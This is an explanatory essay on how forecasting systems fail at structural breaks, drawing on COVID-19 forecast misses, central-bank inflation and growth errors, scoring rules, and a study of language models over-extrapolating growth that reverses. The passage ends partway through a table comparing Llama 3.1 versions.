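# How forecasting and advisory AI should behave during regime changes

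## What a regime change is and what it asks of a forecasting system

Forecasting systems use past records to estimate what will happen next. Central banks use them to forecast inflation, health agencies to forecast epidemics, and governments to estimate the risk of armed conflict. This works as long as the process that produced the records stays roughly the same. A regime change, which economists also call a structural break, is a lasting change in that process. After it, the relationships a system learned earlier no longer hold.

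During the Delta wave of COVID-19 in the United States, for example, cases rose well above forecasts. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2021), which gathers forecasts from dozens of research teams, combined 40 models on 12 July 2021 to forecast new cases in the week ending 7 August. Its 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the outcome 95 times in 100, ran from 54,256 to 382,752. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that the country was averaging 107,143 new cases a day in early August. That is about 750,000 a week, nearly twice the top of the interval. CDC's *Put on Your Masks and Thinking Caps* (2021), a weekly bulletin from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives similar daily averages of 96,454 and then 114,190 for the two weeks to 11 August. A later forecast was also far too low. Bloomberg's *Covid Increase in Hot-Spot U.S. States Is Forecast to Worsen* (2021) gave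 the combined models' central figure for the week ending 14 August as 306,909. The count was 896,980, according to Metaculus' *How many new coronavirus cases will the United States report* (2021), a question on a public forecasting site.

Delta spread faster than earlier variants, so growth rates learned in the spring, when cases were falling, no longer applied. For a forecaster, a change is lasting if it lasts longer than the forecast period. This one lasted well over four weeks, so it qualifies even though a wave ends by itself.

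### Kinds of change

Statisticians call a series stationary if its mean and variance stay constant over time. Few real series behave like that. The average age at death in London was around 45 in the 1860s and is close to 80 now, and as Hendry and Pretis, in *All Change!*, point out, today's lifespans are not unlikely draws from the old distribution. They come from a different one. Slow evolution of this kind causes forecasters trouble too, but sudden changes do most of the damage, and they come in several forms:

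- A shift in level, or location shift: UK births per thousand people dropped sharply after the contraceptive pill arrived.
- A change in volatility: UK wage inflation was fairly calm in the fifty years before 1914 and swung widely in the fifty years after.
- A change in the relation between variables: if a new variant is milder, a thousand cases send fewer people to hospital than a thousand cases used to.
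- A change in measurement: when people start testing themselves at home, reported cases can fall while infections rise.
- A change caused by people responding to policy: households cut their spending less after a tax rise they know to be temporary than past tax rises would suggest.

COVID-19 case counts are a real example of a change in measurement. The definition of a reported case changed during the pandemic and differed between states, as Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) note in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. A forecaster who sees only the reported series can't easily tell whether the disease or the counting has changed.

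The user of a forecast can cause a break by changing policy, because people respond to the change. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that people's decisions depend on their expectations, which depend on the policy in force. A new policy therefore changes the relations that an economic model has estimated from the past. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

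His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of high inflation to go with high output and low unemployment. Suppose that sellers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each mistakes part of the general rise for stronger demand for its own goods. Then

$$\text{output above trend} = b \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation}).$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for many years, so everyone expects 2%. In a year with 3% inflation, output is 0.5% above trend. An economist who fits a line through such years correctly finds a slope of 0.5. The government uses this line to predict that permanent 5% inflation would raise output by 1.5%. But the line holds only while people expect 2% inflation, and the policy would lead them to expect 5%. The gain would then be 0.5 × (5 − 5), which is zero.

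Lucas judged the conclusion to be "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts, since expectations often adjust slowly and forecasters can keep re-estimating their models. His counterexample was the temporary tax rise, which changes behaviour at once. But he thought the problem was fundamental for comparing policies, however well the model had predicted in the past.

### Rare draws in an unchanged regime

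A 95% interval should miss one time in twenty even if nothing has changed, so a single miss proves little. If misses were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 8,000 tries (0.05³), and a new regime would be a much better explanation than bad luck. But misses usually aren't independent. Two four-week-ahead forecasts issued a week apart both depend on what happens in the three weeks they share, and a national surge pushes many states out of their intervals at once. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, who include the leaders of the Forecast Hub, allow for this when they judge their own forecasts. They would expect an occasional bad week, but they take failures in several consecutive weeks, and again in separate waves, as a sign of a systematic fault. They also warn against looking only at weeks with improbable outcomes, because even an excellent forecaster looks poor in those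 weeks.

What to do after an extreme event depends on whether it came from a rare draw or a regime change. The old model is still the best guide after a rare draw, and changing it does harm, but after a regime change it will probably miss again. Hendry and Pretis remark that "once in a hundred years" can become "once a decade". That change raises the chance of seeing at least one such event in ten years from about 10% to about 65%. One such event could occur at either rate, so it does not by itself show which rate now applies.

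Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, stresses that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. For instance, two coefficients can shift in ways that cancel out, leaving performance unchanged. Rossi advises evaluating the forecasts themselves over short stretches of time, instead of testing the parameters for breaks or averaging performance over the whole record.

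### Grading forecasts that carry probabilities

A probability forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes instead of naming only one. The simplest check on a set of prediction intervals is their coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside them. Well-calibrated 95% intervals have a coverage of about 95%. Lopez and colleagues found that the coverage of 95% intervals for US case forecasts dropped below 50% while the large waves were growing.

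Coverage alone is easy to game, because an interval from zero to the whole population never misses. Evaluators therefore also compare a system with a deliberately simple baseline forecast. The Hub's baseline takes last week's count as its central forecast for each of the next four weeks and sets the uncertainty around it from past errors of the same rule. Although this rule is simple, only seven of 22 teams' models beat the baseline at state level.

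The comparison needs a score, and the score should be proper, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting what they actually believe. For yes/no questions the usual choice is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ and reports $p$ expects a score of

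$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. Compare the plain distance $|p - o|$, which seems just as reasonable. Someone who believes 70% expects 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, so that score rewards false certainty.

For quantities such as case counts or inflation rates, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the same idea. Pick a threshold $x$ and ask whether the outcome will be at or below it. The forecast implies a probability $F(x)$ for that question, and the question has its own Brier score. The CRPS adds these up over all thresholds:

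$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{y} F(x)^2\,dx + \int_{y}^{\infty} (1 - F(x))^2\,dx,$$

where $y$ is the outcome. For thresholds below $y$ the answer to the question is no, so the Brier score is $F(x)^2$; from $y$ upwards the answer is yes, and the score is $(1 - F(x))^2$. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

Epidemic forecasters often publish only a median and a few intervals, which isn't enough to compute the integral. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend the weighted interval score (WIS), which approximates it. Each interval from $l$ to $u$ with stated probability $1 - \alpha$ first gets an interval score: its width $u - l$, plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the outcome fell outside. For a 95% interval $\alpha$ is 0.05, so every unit of miss costs 40. The WIS then combines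 the $K$ intervals with the median $m$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + 1/2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

Two forecasts of next week's cases, in thousands, both have a median of 100. The narrow one has a 95% interval of 80 to 120, and the wide one has 40 to 200. If a wave arrives and the count is 220, the narrow interval has a width of 40 and misses by 100, so its interval score is 40 + 40 × 100 = 4,040. Multiplying that by 0.025 gives 101, adding half the median's error (60) gives 161, and dividing by 1.5 gives about 107.

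| Forecast | WIS if the count is 110 | WIS if the count is 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 80 to 120 | 4 | 107 |
| Wide, 40 to 200 | 6 | 56 |

The wide forecast is much better in the wave and slightly worse in the quiet week. Over a year with 51 quiet weeks and one wave week, the narrow forecast averages 6.0 and the wide one 7.0, so the annual average favours the narrow forecast even though it failed in the week that mattered. This is a good reason to follow Rossi and look at performance over short stretches.

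Proper scores can also rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with mean 60 and standard deviation 31 to one with mean 80 and standard deviation 27, when the outcome is 190. The lower forecast gets the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, because its tails are a little heavier. The higher forecast gets the better WIS because it was closer. If the forecasts were for hospital beds, a planner preparing for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under the lower forecast and 128 under the higher, so closeness seems more useful here. The choice of score can also reverse a ranking of AI models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable language models did worse on a continuous score but better on Brier scores computed from the same forecasts.

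### Numbers and advice

All these scores apply to forecasting systems, which output numbers. An advisory system recommends an action or answers in words, as a chatbot does when a hospital manager asks whether to postpone operations. Many products do both, but the difference matters after a break because verbal advice can be too vague to score. Coverage can't be calculated for "Cases may rise in the coming weeks", and no outcome can refute it. Such advice can become less accurate for months without the decline appearing in any statistic, unless someone requires the system to give probabilities as well.

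Advice is also more exposed than forecasting to the Lucas critique. To recommend a policy, a system has to estimate what would happen under it, and people may respond to the policy in ways that past records don't show. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence of good advice. Lucas allowed that people's responses can become predictable if a government follows a stable rule that the public understands. But governments in a crisis tend to improvise one-off measures, which don't provide that basis for prediction.

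### Detect, warn, fall back, defer

A system has four jobs during a regime change. It has to detect the change, in practice by recognizing that its errors have become too large or too one-sided to be due to chance. It has to warn its users and fall back on something more robust, such as a simpler model or a fixed rule. Where a person or another forecaster would do better, it should defer by passing the case to them instead of issuing its own answer.

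Each of these has drawbacks. An alarm that goes off too readily sends users to a worse fallback for no reason. The fallback also has weaknesses. The Hub's baseline predicts no change, which is wrong when a wave is growing, and Lopez and colleagues attribute its good performance relative to most teams in such phases to its wide intervals. Deferring to a person helps only if that person is better than the system, which people tend to assume and seldom check.

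A forecaster can issue a correct warning about uncertainty without widening its forecast intervals. The U.S. Department of Health & Human Services' *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021), a notice from early August, said that more outcomes than expected had fallen outside the intervals and urged caution. The national forecast on the same page ranged from 350,000 to 1,800,000 cases for a week about four weeks ahead. The top of that range was about five times the bottom, compared with seven times in the July forecast, so the range had narrowed in relative terms.

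All four jobs are harder because a system is least able to judge its own accuracy when its past is least relevant. Most systems estimate their uncertainty from their past errors. Suppose the typical weekly error has been 10 for a year, and a break raises it to 50. Two weeks later, the average over the last 52 weeks is (50 × 10 + 2 × 50) / 52, or about 11.5, far below the true figure of 50. Averaging over fewer weeks makes the estimate respond faster to a break, but also makes it more sensitive to noise.

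The pattern also appears in influenza forecasts and outside the United States. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found that the combined US influenza forecast's 95% intervals covered between 78% and 90% of outcomes, depending on the season and the forecast horizon, and that coverage declined in periods of rapid change. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* describes forecasts that were too low at the start of waves and too high at their peaks, as one would expect from models that carry the latest trend forward. The Australian intervals were wide enough to contain most of the observed peaks.

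More computing power won't remove the difficulty, because part of it is a matter of logic. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that when the right answers for new inputs are unknown, nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy on them without assuming something about how the world has shifted. For example, a model that diagnoses influenza from symptoms might receive many more feverish patients one week. The mix of patients may have changed while a fever remains as likely to indicate influenza as before, or influenza may have become more common, so that a fever points to it more strongly than the model learned. The incoming symptoms can look identical in both cases, but the model's error rate differs.

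Forecasters are better off than this in one respect, because they eventually see the outcomes they tried to predict. But in the summer of 2021, reported US COVID-19 cases rose almost tenfold in under eight weeks. Anyone who waited for a four-week-ahead forecast to come due before doubting the model would have waited about half that time.

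## Why economic models kept predicting the old world after 2008 and 2021

Waiting for outcomes helps little if a model repeats the same error after they arrive. Many economic models do this after a location shift, a lasting change in the average of a series. The econometrician David Hendry and several co-authors attribute the error to the way these models forecast that a series will return to its average after straying from it. This works well in ordinary times, but after a shift the models keep forecasting a return to the old average.

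### The arithmetic of a location shift

Take a simple model of quarterly inflation, in per cent:

$$y_t = m + r\,(y_{t-1} - m) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $m$ is the long-run average, and $r$ is the share of any gap from that average that remains in the next quarter. With $m = 2$ and $r = 0.8$, if inflation is 3% now, the forecast is 2.8% for the next quarter and 2.64% for the one after.

Suppose that $m$ moves to 6 and the forecaster doesn't know. If inflation is now $y$, next quarter's figure will average $6 + 0.8(y - 6)$, or $1.2 + 0.8y$. The model still gives $2 + 0.8(y - 2)$, or $0.4 + 0.8y$. Noise aside, the forecast is too low by 0.8 whatever the current level of inflation. In general the shortfall is

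$$(1 - r)(m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}}) = 0.2 \times 4 = 0.8.$$

Unless someone changes the model, the shortfall is 0.8 percentage points in the first quarter after the shift and still 0.8 ten years later. In the data, the shift looks like a smooth rise rather than a jump. Inflation starts at 2% and climbs to 2.8% after one quarter, 3.4% after two and 5.3% after eight. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, expect most location shifts to show up as smooth movements like this.

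Forecasts further ahead are worse, because the model has more time to pull inflation back towards 2%. For a forecast $h$ quarters ahead the shortfall is $(1 - r^h) \times 4$, a result that Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, derive for this same equation. Once inflation has settled at its new average of 6%, the forecasts look like this:

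| Quarters ahead | Forecast (%) | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Errors look tolerable to a forecaster who checks only the next quarter, but longer forecasts miss most of the shift. Central banks rely on these longer forecasts because interest rates take a year or more to affect prices.

Re-estimating the model helps only slowly. After 100 quarters at 2% and eight quarters of climbing, the whole-record average is still about 2.2%. Re-estimation also tends to push $r$ towards 1, because the equation can fit a series that stays far from its old average only by treating every gap as long-lived. A higher $r$ weakens the pull back to the average and shrinks the forecast error, but the model then describes the past wrongly.

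If only $r$ changes, the forecast errors grow but cancel out over time. Suppose $r$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while $m$ stays at 2. When inflation is at 4%, the old model forecasts 3.6% and the outcome averages 3%. When inflation is at 0%, it forecasts 0.4% and the outcome averages 1%. The errors don't cancel if the change in $r$ also moves the average. The original equation can be written as $y_t = 0.4 + 0.8y_{t-1}$, which has an average of 0.4/(1 − 0.8) = 2. If 0.8 rises to 0.9 and 0.4 stays the same, the average doubles to 4.

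### Why leaving things out is usually harmless

Every economic model omits something, but Castle, Clements and Hendry show why omissions are not usually the cause of forecast failures. Suppose that inflation also rises by half a point whenever import price growth is one point above its own average, and that the model ignores import prices. Its forecasts will be too low in some quarters and too high in others. But the same errors occurred throughout the period used to estimate the model, so a prediction interval based on them is already wide enough. The model forecasts less well than a complete one would, but about as well as its past errors would suggest. Exceptions, such as a model that leaves out the average itself, are easy to avoid.

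The omission starts to matter when the missing variable shifts. If average import price growth rises by four points and stays there, the omitted term averages two points, so forecasts are too low by two points on average. Even a model that described the past perfectly would fail after a shift in $m$.

Castle and colleagues tested this on British economic growth from early 2008 to 2011. One of their models, a vector autoregression, forecast growth, inflation and the interest rate from the recent values of all three. Estimated on data up to 2007, it overpredicted annual growth by an average of 1.2 percentage points, even though it forecast only one quarter ahead and received the latest figures each time. A version with added terms for past outliers and shifts, meant to fit history more closely, overpredicted by 1.9 points. The team then rearranged the first model to forecast from recent changes,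 which removed the old average. The average error fell to 0.02 points with the same estimated coefficients, so the old average was the likely cause of the overprediction.

Hendry extends the criticism to dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which many central banks use. These models derive the economy's path from assumptions about how households and firms plan ahead, and they usually assume that people form expectations from the true probabilities of future events. In VoxEU's *Why DSGEs crash during crises*, Hendry and Grayham Mizon argue that the mathematics works only while those probabilities stay the same. If they shift, an average based on the old probabilities gives a biased forecast. Hendry and Mizon compare a DSGE model to a fire station that burns down whenever a fire breaks out. *[nerdy] Reply to Hendry and Mizon*, a post on the economics blog longandvariable, answers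 that the criticism applies to versions with fixed parameters and variances, and that economists already had versions in which both can change.

### The forecasts of 2008–09

In October 2007 the research staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York forecast that the US economy would grow by 2.6% in 2008. It shrank by 3.3%, according to the bank's post-mortem, *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011). The forecast missed by 5.9 points, while past errors had suggested a 70% chance of missing by no more than 1.3. The staff's April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was too low by 4.4 points, or more than six million people, while the same 70% range was 0.7 points either way. If errors followed a normal distribution, the unemployment miss would be about six standard deviations.

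The growth forecast looked less bad at first because early GDP figures for 2008 showed only a mild fall, which statisticians later revised to a much larger one. Unemployment figures barely change after publication, and Potter considers them the better test.

The margins were narrow because they were based on forecast errors from 1986 to 2006, a calm period that economists call the Great Moderation. In *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, Ng and Tambalotti (2012) examined how much this calm made the recession look nearly impossible in advance. Until autumn 2008, New York Fed staff gave less than a 15% chance of a recession as deep as the one under way. Robert Barro, an economist on the bank's advisory panel, then pointed out that US share prices had fallen about as far as they had in countries that went on to suffer depressions. Adding that relationship, which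 came from evidence outside the recent US record, raised the estimate to about 50%.

Potter mostly explains why the bank's staff failed to see the crisis coming. They had found no convincing evidence that houses were overvalued, had given too little attention to new kinds of mortgage finance, and had underestimated how much trouble in banks and trouble in the wider economy would worsen each other. Their forecasts for 2010, made after the recession had begun, were quite accurate, although growth in 2011 was weaker than they expected. Liberty Street Economics' *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018) reports that the bank's DSGE model also did respectably in the slow recovery, matching private forecasters and beating the median forecast of Federal Reserve policymakers on growth. Structural models can therefore forecast the years after a crisis reasonably well, even though, as Hendry and Mizon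 (2012) point out, almost none forecast the crisis itself.

Britain's record looks more like the worked example. David Stockton, a former research director at the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasts in 2012. Central Banking's *Stockton review finds Bank of England’s forecasting ability wanting* reported that they had become noticeably worse since the crisis and were marginally worse than outside forecasts. They had repeatedly overpredicted growth and underpredicted inflation. Stockton broadly accepted the Bank's explanation but doubted that it accounted for the persistence of the errors. A passage quoted in *Forecast errors*, a speech by rate-setting committee member Broadbent (2013), suggests inertia in the forecasting process or problems with the "paradigm" behind it as other causes. According to Investment Week's *BoE review highlights weaknesses in forecasting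 ability*, Stockton also criticised the committee for not analysing its errors systematically.

The longest run of one-sided errors came from the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the British government's official forecasts. For a decade, it overpredicted productivity growth five years ahead. In the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*, Hendry and John Muellbauer blame the forecasts' pull towards the pre-crisis average. They report that a version of a similar model, adapted to follow shifts, had a typical error 75% smaller over the decade from 2010. Forecasters couldn't have been expected to know in 2009 that productivity growth would stay low, but by 2015 they had several years of evidence.

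Some British forecasts stayed accurate during the same recession. Output fell by 6% but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, whereas a 2% fall in output in the early 1990s had raised it from 7% to 10%. A model that tied unemployment to output would have predicted far too many job losses. Castle, Clements and Hendry forecast unemployment well by relating it to the gap between real interest rates and real growth, which took account of the Bank of England's sharp interest rate cuts. A crisis can therefore break one relation and leave another intact, so a forecaster has to check each series separately.

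### Britain's inflation after 2021

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of the year and return towards the 2% target by the end of 2023. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. The forecast was quarterly, and quarterly inflation figures peaked at 10.8%, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) breaks this error down by estimating what the forecast would have been if the staff had known about certain later events.

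| Source of the 8.2-point error | Points | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | About 4 | An unknown input |
| World export prices, with their usual effect | Almost 1 | An unknown input |
| World export prices, extra effect | About 2 | A changed relation |
| Everything else, net | About 1 | Mixed |

Energy therefore accounts for about half of the error. The Bank takes its gas price path from financial markets rather than forecasting it, and the path it used in August 2021 was 77% below the actual price a year later. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the usual explanation, though by the Bank's figures gas prices had already risen more than 600% in the year to January 2022. Either way, this mistake came from the market path, not the Bank's inflation model.

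The Bank counts both export-price rows as global factors, and together they explain most of the rest, but they are different kinds of error. The first covers prices that rose more than the staff expected. The second covers how unusually quickly and fully British firms passed these increases on to customers, so a forecaster who had known every world price in advance would still have missed it. The second figure is also the least certain in the table, because the staff estimated it by examining which goods had become more expensive, not by running a model.

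*Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), the Bank's technical companion, makes a similar calculation with the Bank's main DSGE model. The staff gave the model the actual paths of energy prices, world prices, the exchange rate, interest rates and government spending. These explained 5.7 points of the 8.2-point error. Energy contributed 3.9 points, world prices 1.9 and a weaker pound 0.4, with a small offset from the other inputs. Perfect knowledge of those inputs would therefore still have left an error of 2.5 points, about 30% of the total. Both this exercise and the Bank's energy estimate use a recent version of the model that treats energy better, so they don't show how well the 2021 version would have done with the right inputs.

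Abiry and colleagues warn that other models could divide the blame differently. For example, an interest rate rise is partly a response to inflation, but the calculation treats it as separate news.

### Inflation that wouldn't go away

The forecasts made after August 2021 are harder to excuse. Two-year-ahead inflation forecasts issued since then have been too low by nearly 2 percentage points on average, and wage growth forecasts by nearly 3. Energy prices can't explain these errors, because wholesale energy prices fell further than the Bank had assumed in its forecasts from November 2021 to August 2022, which should have made inflation lower than forecast two years later.

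The Bank of England's main explanation is that high inflation raised wages, and higher wages then raised prices. In one model, this second-round effect added nearly one percentage point to inflation in late 2023. The Bank also thinks a more lasting change is possible, in which workers have become less willing to accept falls in real pay or firms now raise prices more for a given rise in wages.

The two explanations correspond to changes in different parameters of the worked example. A lasting rise in wage and price growth would be a shift in $m$, and the forecasts would stay too low until someone revised them. If inflation merely takes longer to return to 2%, $r$ has risen but $m$ hasn't. The forecast errors are then one-sided while inflation is far above its average, but not over many years. Starting from 10.8%, the model forecasts 5.6% a year later with $r = 0.8$, and 7.8% with $r = 0.9$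 and the average held at 2%. The old model's forecasts would be too low while inflation fell, then become accurate again without any correction.

The slow return fits headline inflation fairly well, since by mid-2024 inflation was back near the path the Bank had forecast in August 2021. But the high inflation lasted longer than a one- or two-year forecast period, so it counts as a regime change for forecasts of that length. Removing the pull towards 2% altogether would also have been a mistake. A forecast in late 2022 that inflation would stay at 10.8% would have been about eight points too high two years later.

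The errors in wage forecasts look more like the result of a shift in average wage growth. In 2015–19 the Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts of wage growth were too high by 0.8 points on average, partly because productivity was weaker than the staff expected. In 2022–25 they were too low by 3.1 points. A model that pulls wage growth towards the average of an earlier period would produce forecasts that were first too high and then too low, but the reversal doesn't prove that this was the cause.

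### Unforeseeable shocks and avoidable errors

The Bank's August 2021 forecast was wrong largely because of a shock that no model could have predicted. The 2023 forecasts show a failure to adapt, because by then the staff knew what had happened to energy prices and had seen several quarters of errors in the same direction. When the rate-setting committee added its own allowance for persistent inflation in 2023 and 2024, the errors shrank. The Bank could therefore have avoided at least part of the problem with information it already had.

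Broadbent attributed forecast errors to familiar shocks, mistakes that someone could have identified at the time, or unknown unknowns, and put structural breaks in the last group. That seems right when a break first occurs, but a forecast that still ignores it five years later looks more like a mistake. Broadbent also conceded that forecasters have an incentive to blame bad luck for their errors, and that outsiders often can't check whether they are right.

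One such check is to repeat the forecast with the correct inputs, as the Bank did. Any error that remains comes from the model, the judgements added to it, or events outside the list of inputs. In a review commissioned by the Bank, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) recommended that staff highlight errors that surprises in the standard inputs can't explain, and meet the committee routinely to discuss whether the economy's structure has changed. Stockton had made a similar criticism twelve years earlier. In the years between, the Bank published regular reviews of its errors, but they covered either long averages or recent misses. The 2026 report was meant to combine the two.

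Adapting can also go wrong, for example when a forecaster treats a temporary spike as permanent. In August 2022, with gas prices at a record, the Bank's central forecast assumed that they would stay high. They fell, and the long decline in output that the Bank forecast that autumn never happened. Hendry and Muellbauer's preferred model accounts well for the 2022 surge in inflation but overpredicted the 2023 rate, partly because it assumed that wages would make up for 80% of price rises. The actual figure fell from 90% to 60% within a year.

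### The case that volatility explains most of it

Many economists think the models were mostly sound and the shocks unusually large. Stock and Watson (2012), in *Disentangling the Channels of the 2007–09 Recession*, examined about 200 US economic series and concluded that the recession came from larger versions of familiar shocks, to which the economy responded in a historically predictable way. According to Econbrowser's *Disentangling the channels of the 2007-2009 recession*, their tests found no significant change in the relations for most of the series, though commodity prices, the length of unemployment and some monetary indicators did seem to behave differently. If Stock and Watson are right, a forecaster who had known the size of the shocks could have used the old model with confidence. But the tests may have missed a change because only a few years of new observations were available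 in 2012.

Broadbent defended the Bank by pointing to the noise in economic data. Annual growth in British output had a standard deviation of about two percentage points, and year-ahead forecasts captured only 30–40% of the variation. In a simulation, Broadbent gave one forecaster the true model and another a model with twice the true effect. When noise was twice as large as the predictable part, the wrong model still gave the better forecast more than 40% of the time. Telling the two apart reliably took about 30 observations, so a few years of poor forecasts are weak evidence that a model is wrong.

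Broadbent states in a footnote that the simulation assumes the variable driving the outcome averages zero. Without that assumption, the wrong model would keep erring in one direction and the audience would find out sooner. Broadbent took it for granted that real models fit the average of their data. After a location shift, however, they fit the average of the old data, so the argument is a much better defence of scattered errors than of the run of one-sided errors that Stockton had found.

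Using more recent data, the Bank also attributes much of the decline in its forecast accuracy to a more volatile economy rather than to particular defects in its own approach. The typical error of its one-year-ahead inflation forecasts rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25. Other forecasters and three statistical and economic models did no better over the past decade, and Bernanke found a similar deterioration at other major central banks.

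The comparison does show that the Bank was no worse than its peers. It is much weaker evidence that the models were sound, because one of the benchmarks is an autoregression, the type of model in the worked example. The Bank estimated it on data from 1997 onwards, a period in which inflation mostly stayed near 2%. It erred in the same direction as the Bank's own forecasts:

| Years ahead | Average shortfall in Bank's inflation forecasts, 2022–25 | Average shortfall in autoregression |
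|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

These averages come from a different sample than the two-point figure for forecasts issued since August 2021. They fit the Bank's explanation that a run of inflationary shocks hit everyone, but they fit Hendry's equally well, because all the models could share the same outdated average.

Greater volatility by itself makes forecast errors larger in both directions. Mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance around it, so the Bank's figures show what share of it was one-sided. For two-year-ahead inflation forecasts in 2022–25, the root mean squared error was 4.9 points and the average error was 3.9, so the one-sided share was 3.9² / 4.9², or about 63%, compared with about 3% in 2015–19. For one-year-ahead forecasts in 2022–25 it was about 26%, so volatility explains the one-year errors better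 than the two-year errors.

A few large shocks in the same direction could still produce a figure like 63%, and the sample is too small to rule this out. For forecasts issued since August 2021, the Bank had 13 errors at one year ahead and only five at three years, all from a single episode.

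## How language models and pretrained forecasters behave at a break

The economic models of 2008 and 2021 failed because they pulled forecasts back towards an old average. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, tend to make the opposite mistake when a series is growing fast. They extend the growth too far and miss the reversal. On such series the more capable models often forecast worse than the weaker ones, as Nick Merrill, Jaeho Lee and Ezra Karger found when they tested about 30 language models for *Is Capability a Liability?*

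### Growth that reverses

Merrill and colleagues asked each model for five percentiles of its forecast, from the 10th to the 90th, and computed the CRPS from them. They compared the models' ranking on the CRPS with their ranking on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from standard AI benchmarks. A rank correlation of +1 means the more capable of any two models always forecast better, −1 means it always forecast worse, and 0 means capability made no consistent difference.

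Their first series came from Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players build empires that grow, go to war and sometimes collapse. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) describes the benchmark, in which software runs a game up to a chosen turn, writes a report on the state of the world, and asks about later turns. The games are new, so no model can have seen the outcomes in its training data. At the shortest of seven horizons, more capable models did much better (correlation +0.67). At the longest, they tended to do worse (correlation −0.42, 95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02).

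The reversal depended on what the models were forecasting. At the longest horizon the correlation was negative for an empire's treasury, territory, population and number of cities, all of which can shrink. Treasuries fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the games. The correlation was positive for the number of technologies an empire had discovered, which can't fall, and for its overall score.

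To test models in a simpler setting than a game, Merrill and colleagues next generated 50 artificial epidemics. Each model saw 60 days of rising infections as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. After those 60 days, a public health measure cut transmission by 30–70%, and cases peaked and fell. The correlation between model capability and forecasting performance was −0.62. It was +0.61 in a control experiment where the series grew in a straight line before a sudden fall, and +0.70 in a version where the fall was permanent. More capable models therefore coped better with an ordinary downward location shift, but did worse when a reversal was combined with faster-than-linear growth.

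Exponential growth produces absurd forecasts if extended for long enough. Cases that double every week grow about a billion-fold in 210 days. The artificial populations had at most a million people, so these epidemics would have peaked even without the health measure. Part of the failure is therefore not expecting that exponential growth must end, with or without such a measure.

The pattern also appeared in real data:

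| Series | Correlation of capability with forecast quality |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices, 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| Influenza, recent US seasons | +0.14 |

Merrill and colleagues picked the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew that the growth had broken off. Those results show how models fail at a reversal, but not how often a user would encounter one. The measles test is better in this respect because it includes every usable season between 1928 and 1962, mild or severe, for a total of 1,339 combinations of state and season. The influenza test was meant to check that the fault isn't common to all disease data. Influenza grows less explosively than measles, and its small positive correlation is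 indistinguishable from zero.

The sample is small, with about 30 models from a handful of companies. The correlations for measles and the game stayed negative when any one company's models were left out, but the 16-week measles correlation shrank to −0.20 without three models from the French company Mistral. The newest model in the sample was Claude Opus 4.6, so newer ones may behave differently. The November version of *ForecastBench-Sim* again reports a failure that appears both in simulated worlds and in historical measles cases.

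Capable models also differ from weak ones in age, design and training, any of which might be the real cause. To narrow this down, Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of one model, Llama 3.1. They used two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and at each size tested a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. All four continued the same 100 artificial epidemics and 100 straight-line series. The table gives the median CRPS at 210 days, where lower is better.

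| Version of Llama 3.1 | Epidemics | Straight-line series |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, instruction-trained | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, instruction-trained | 23,000 | 5.4 |

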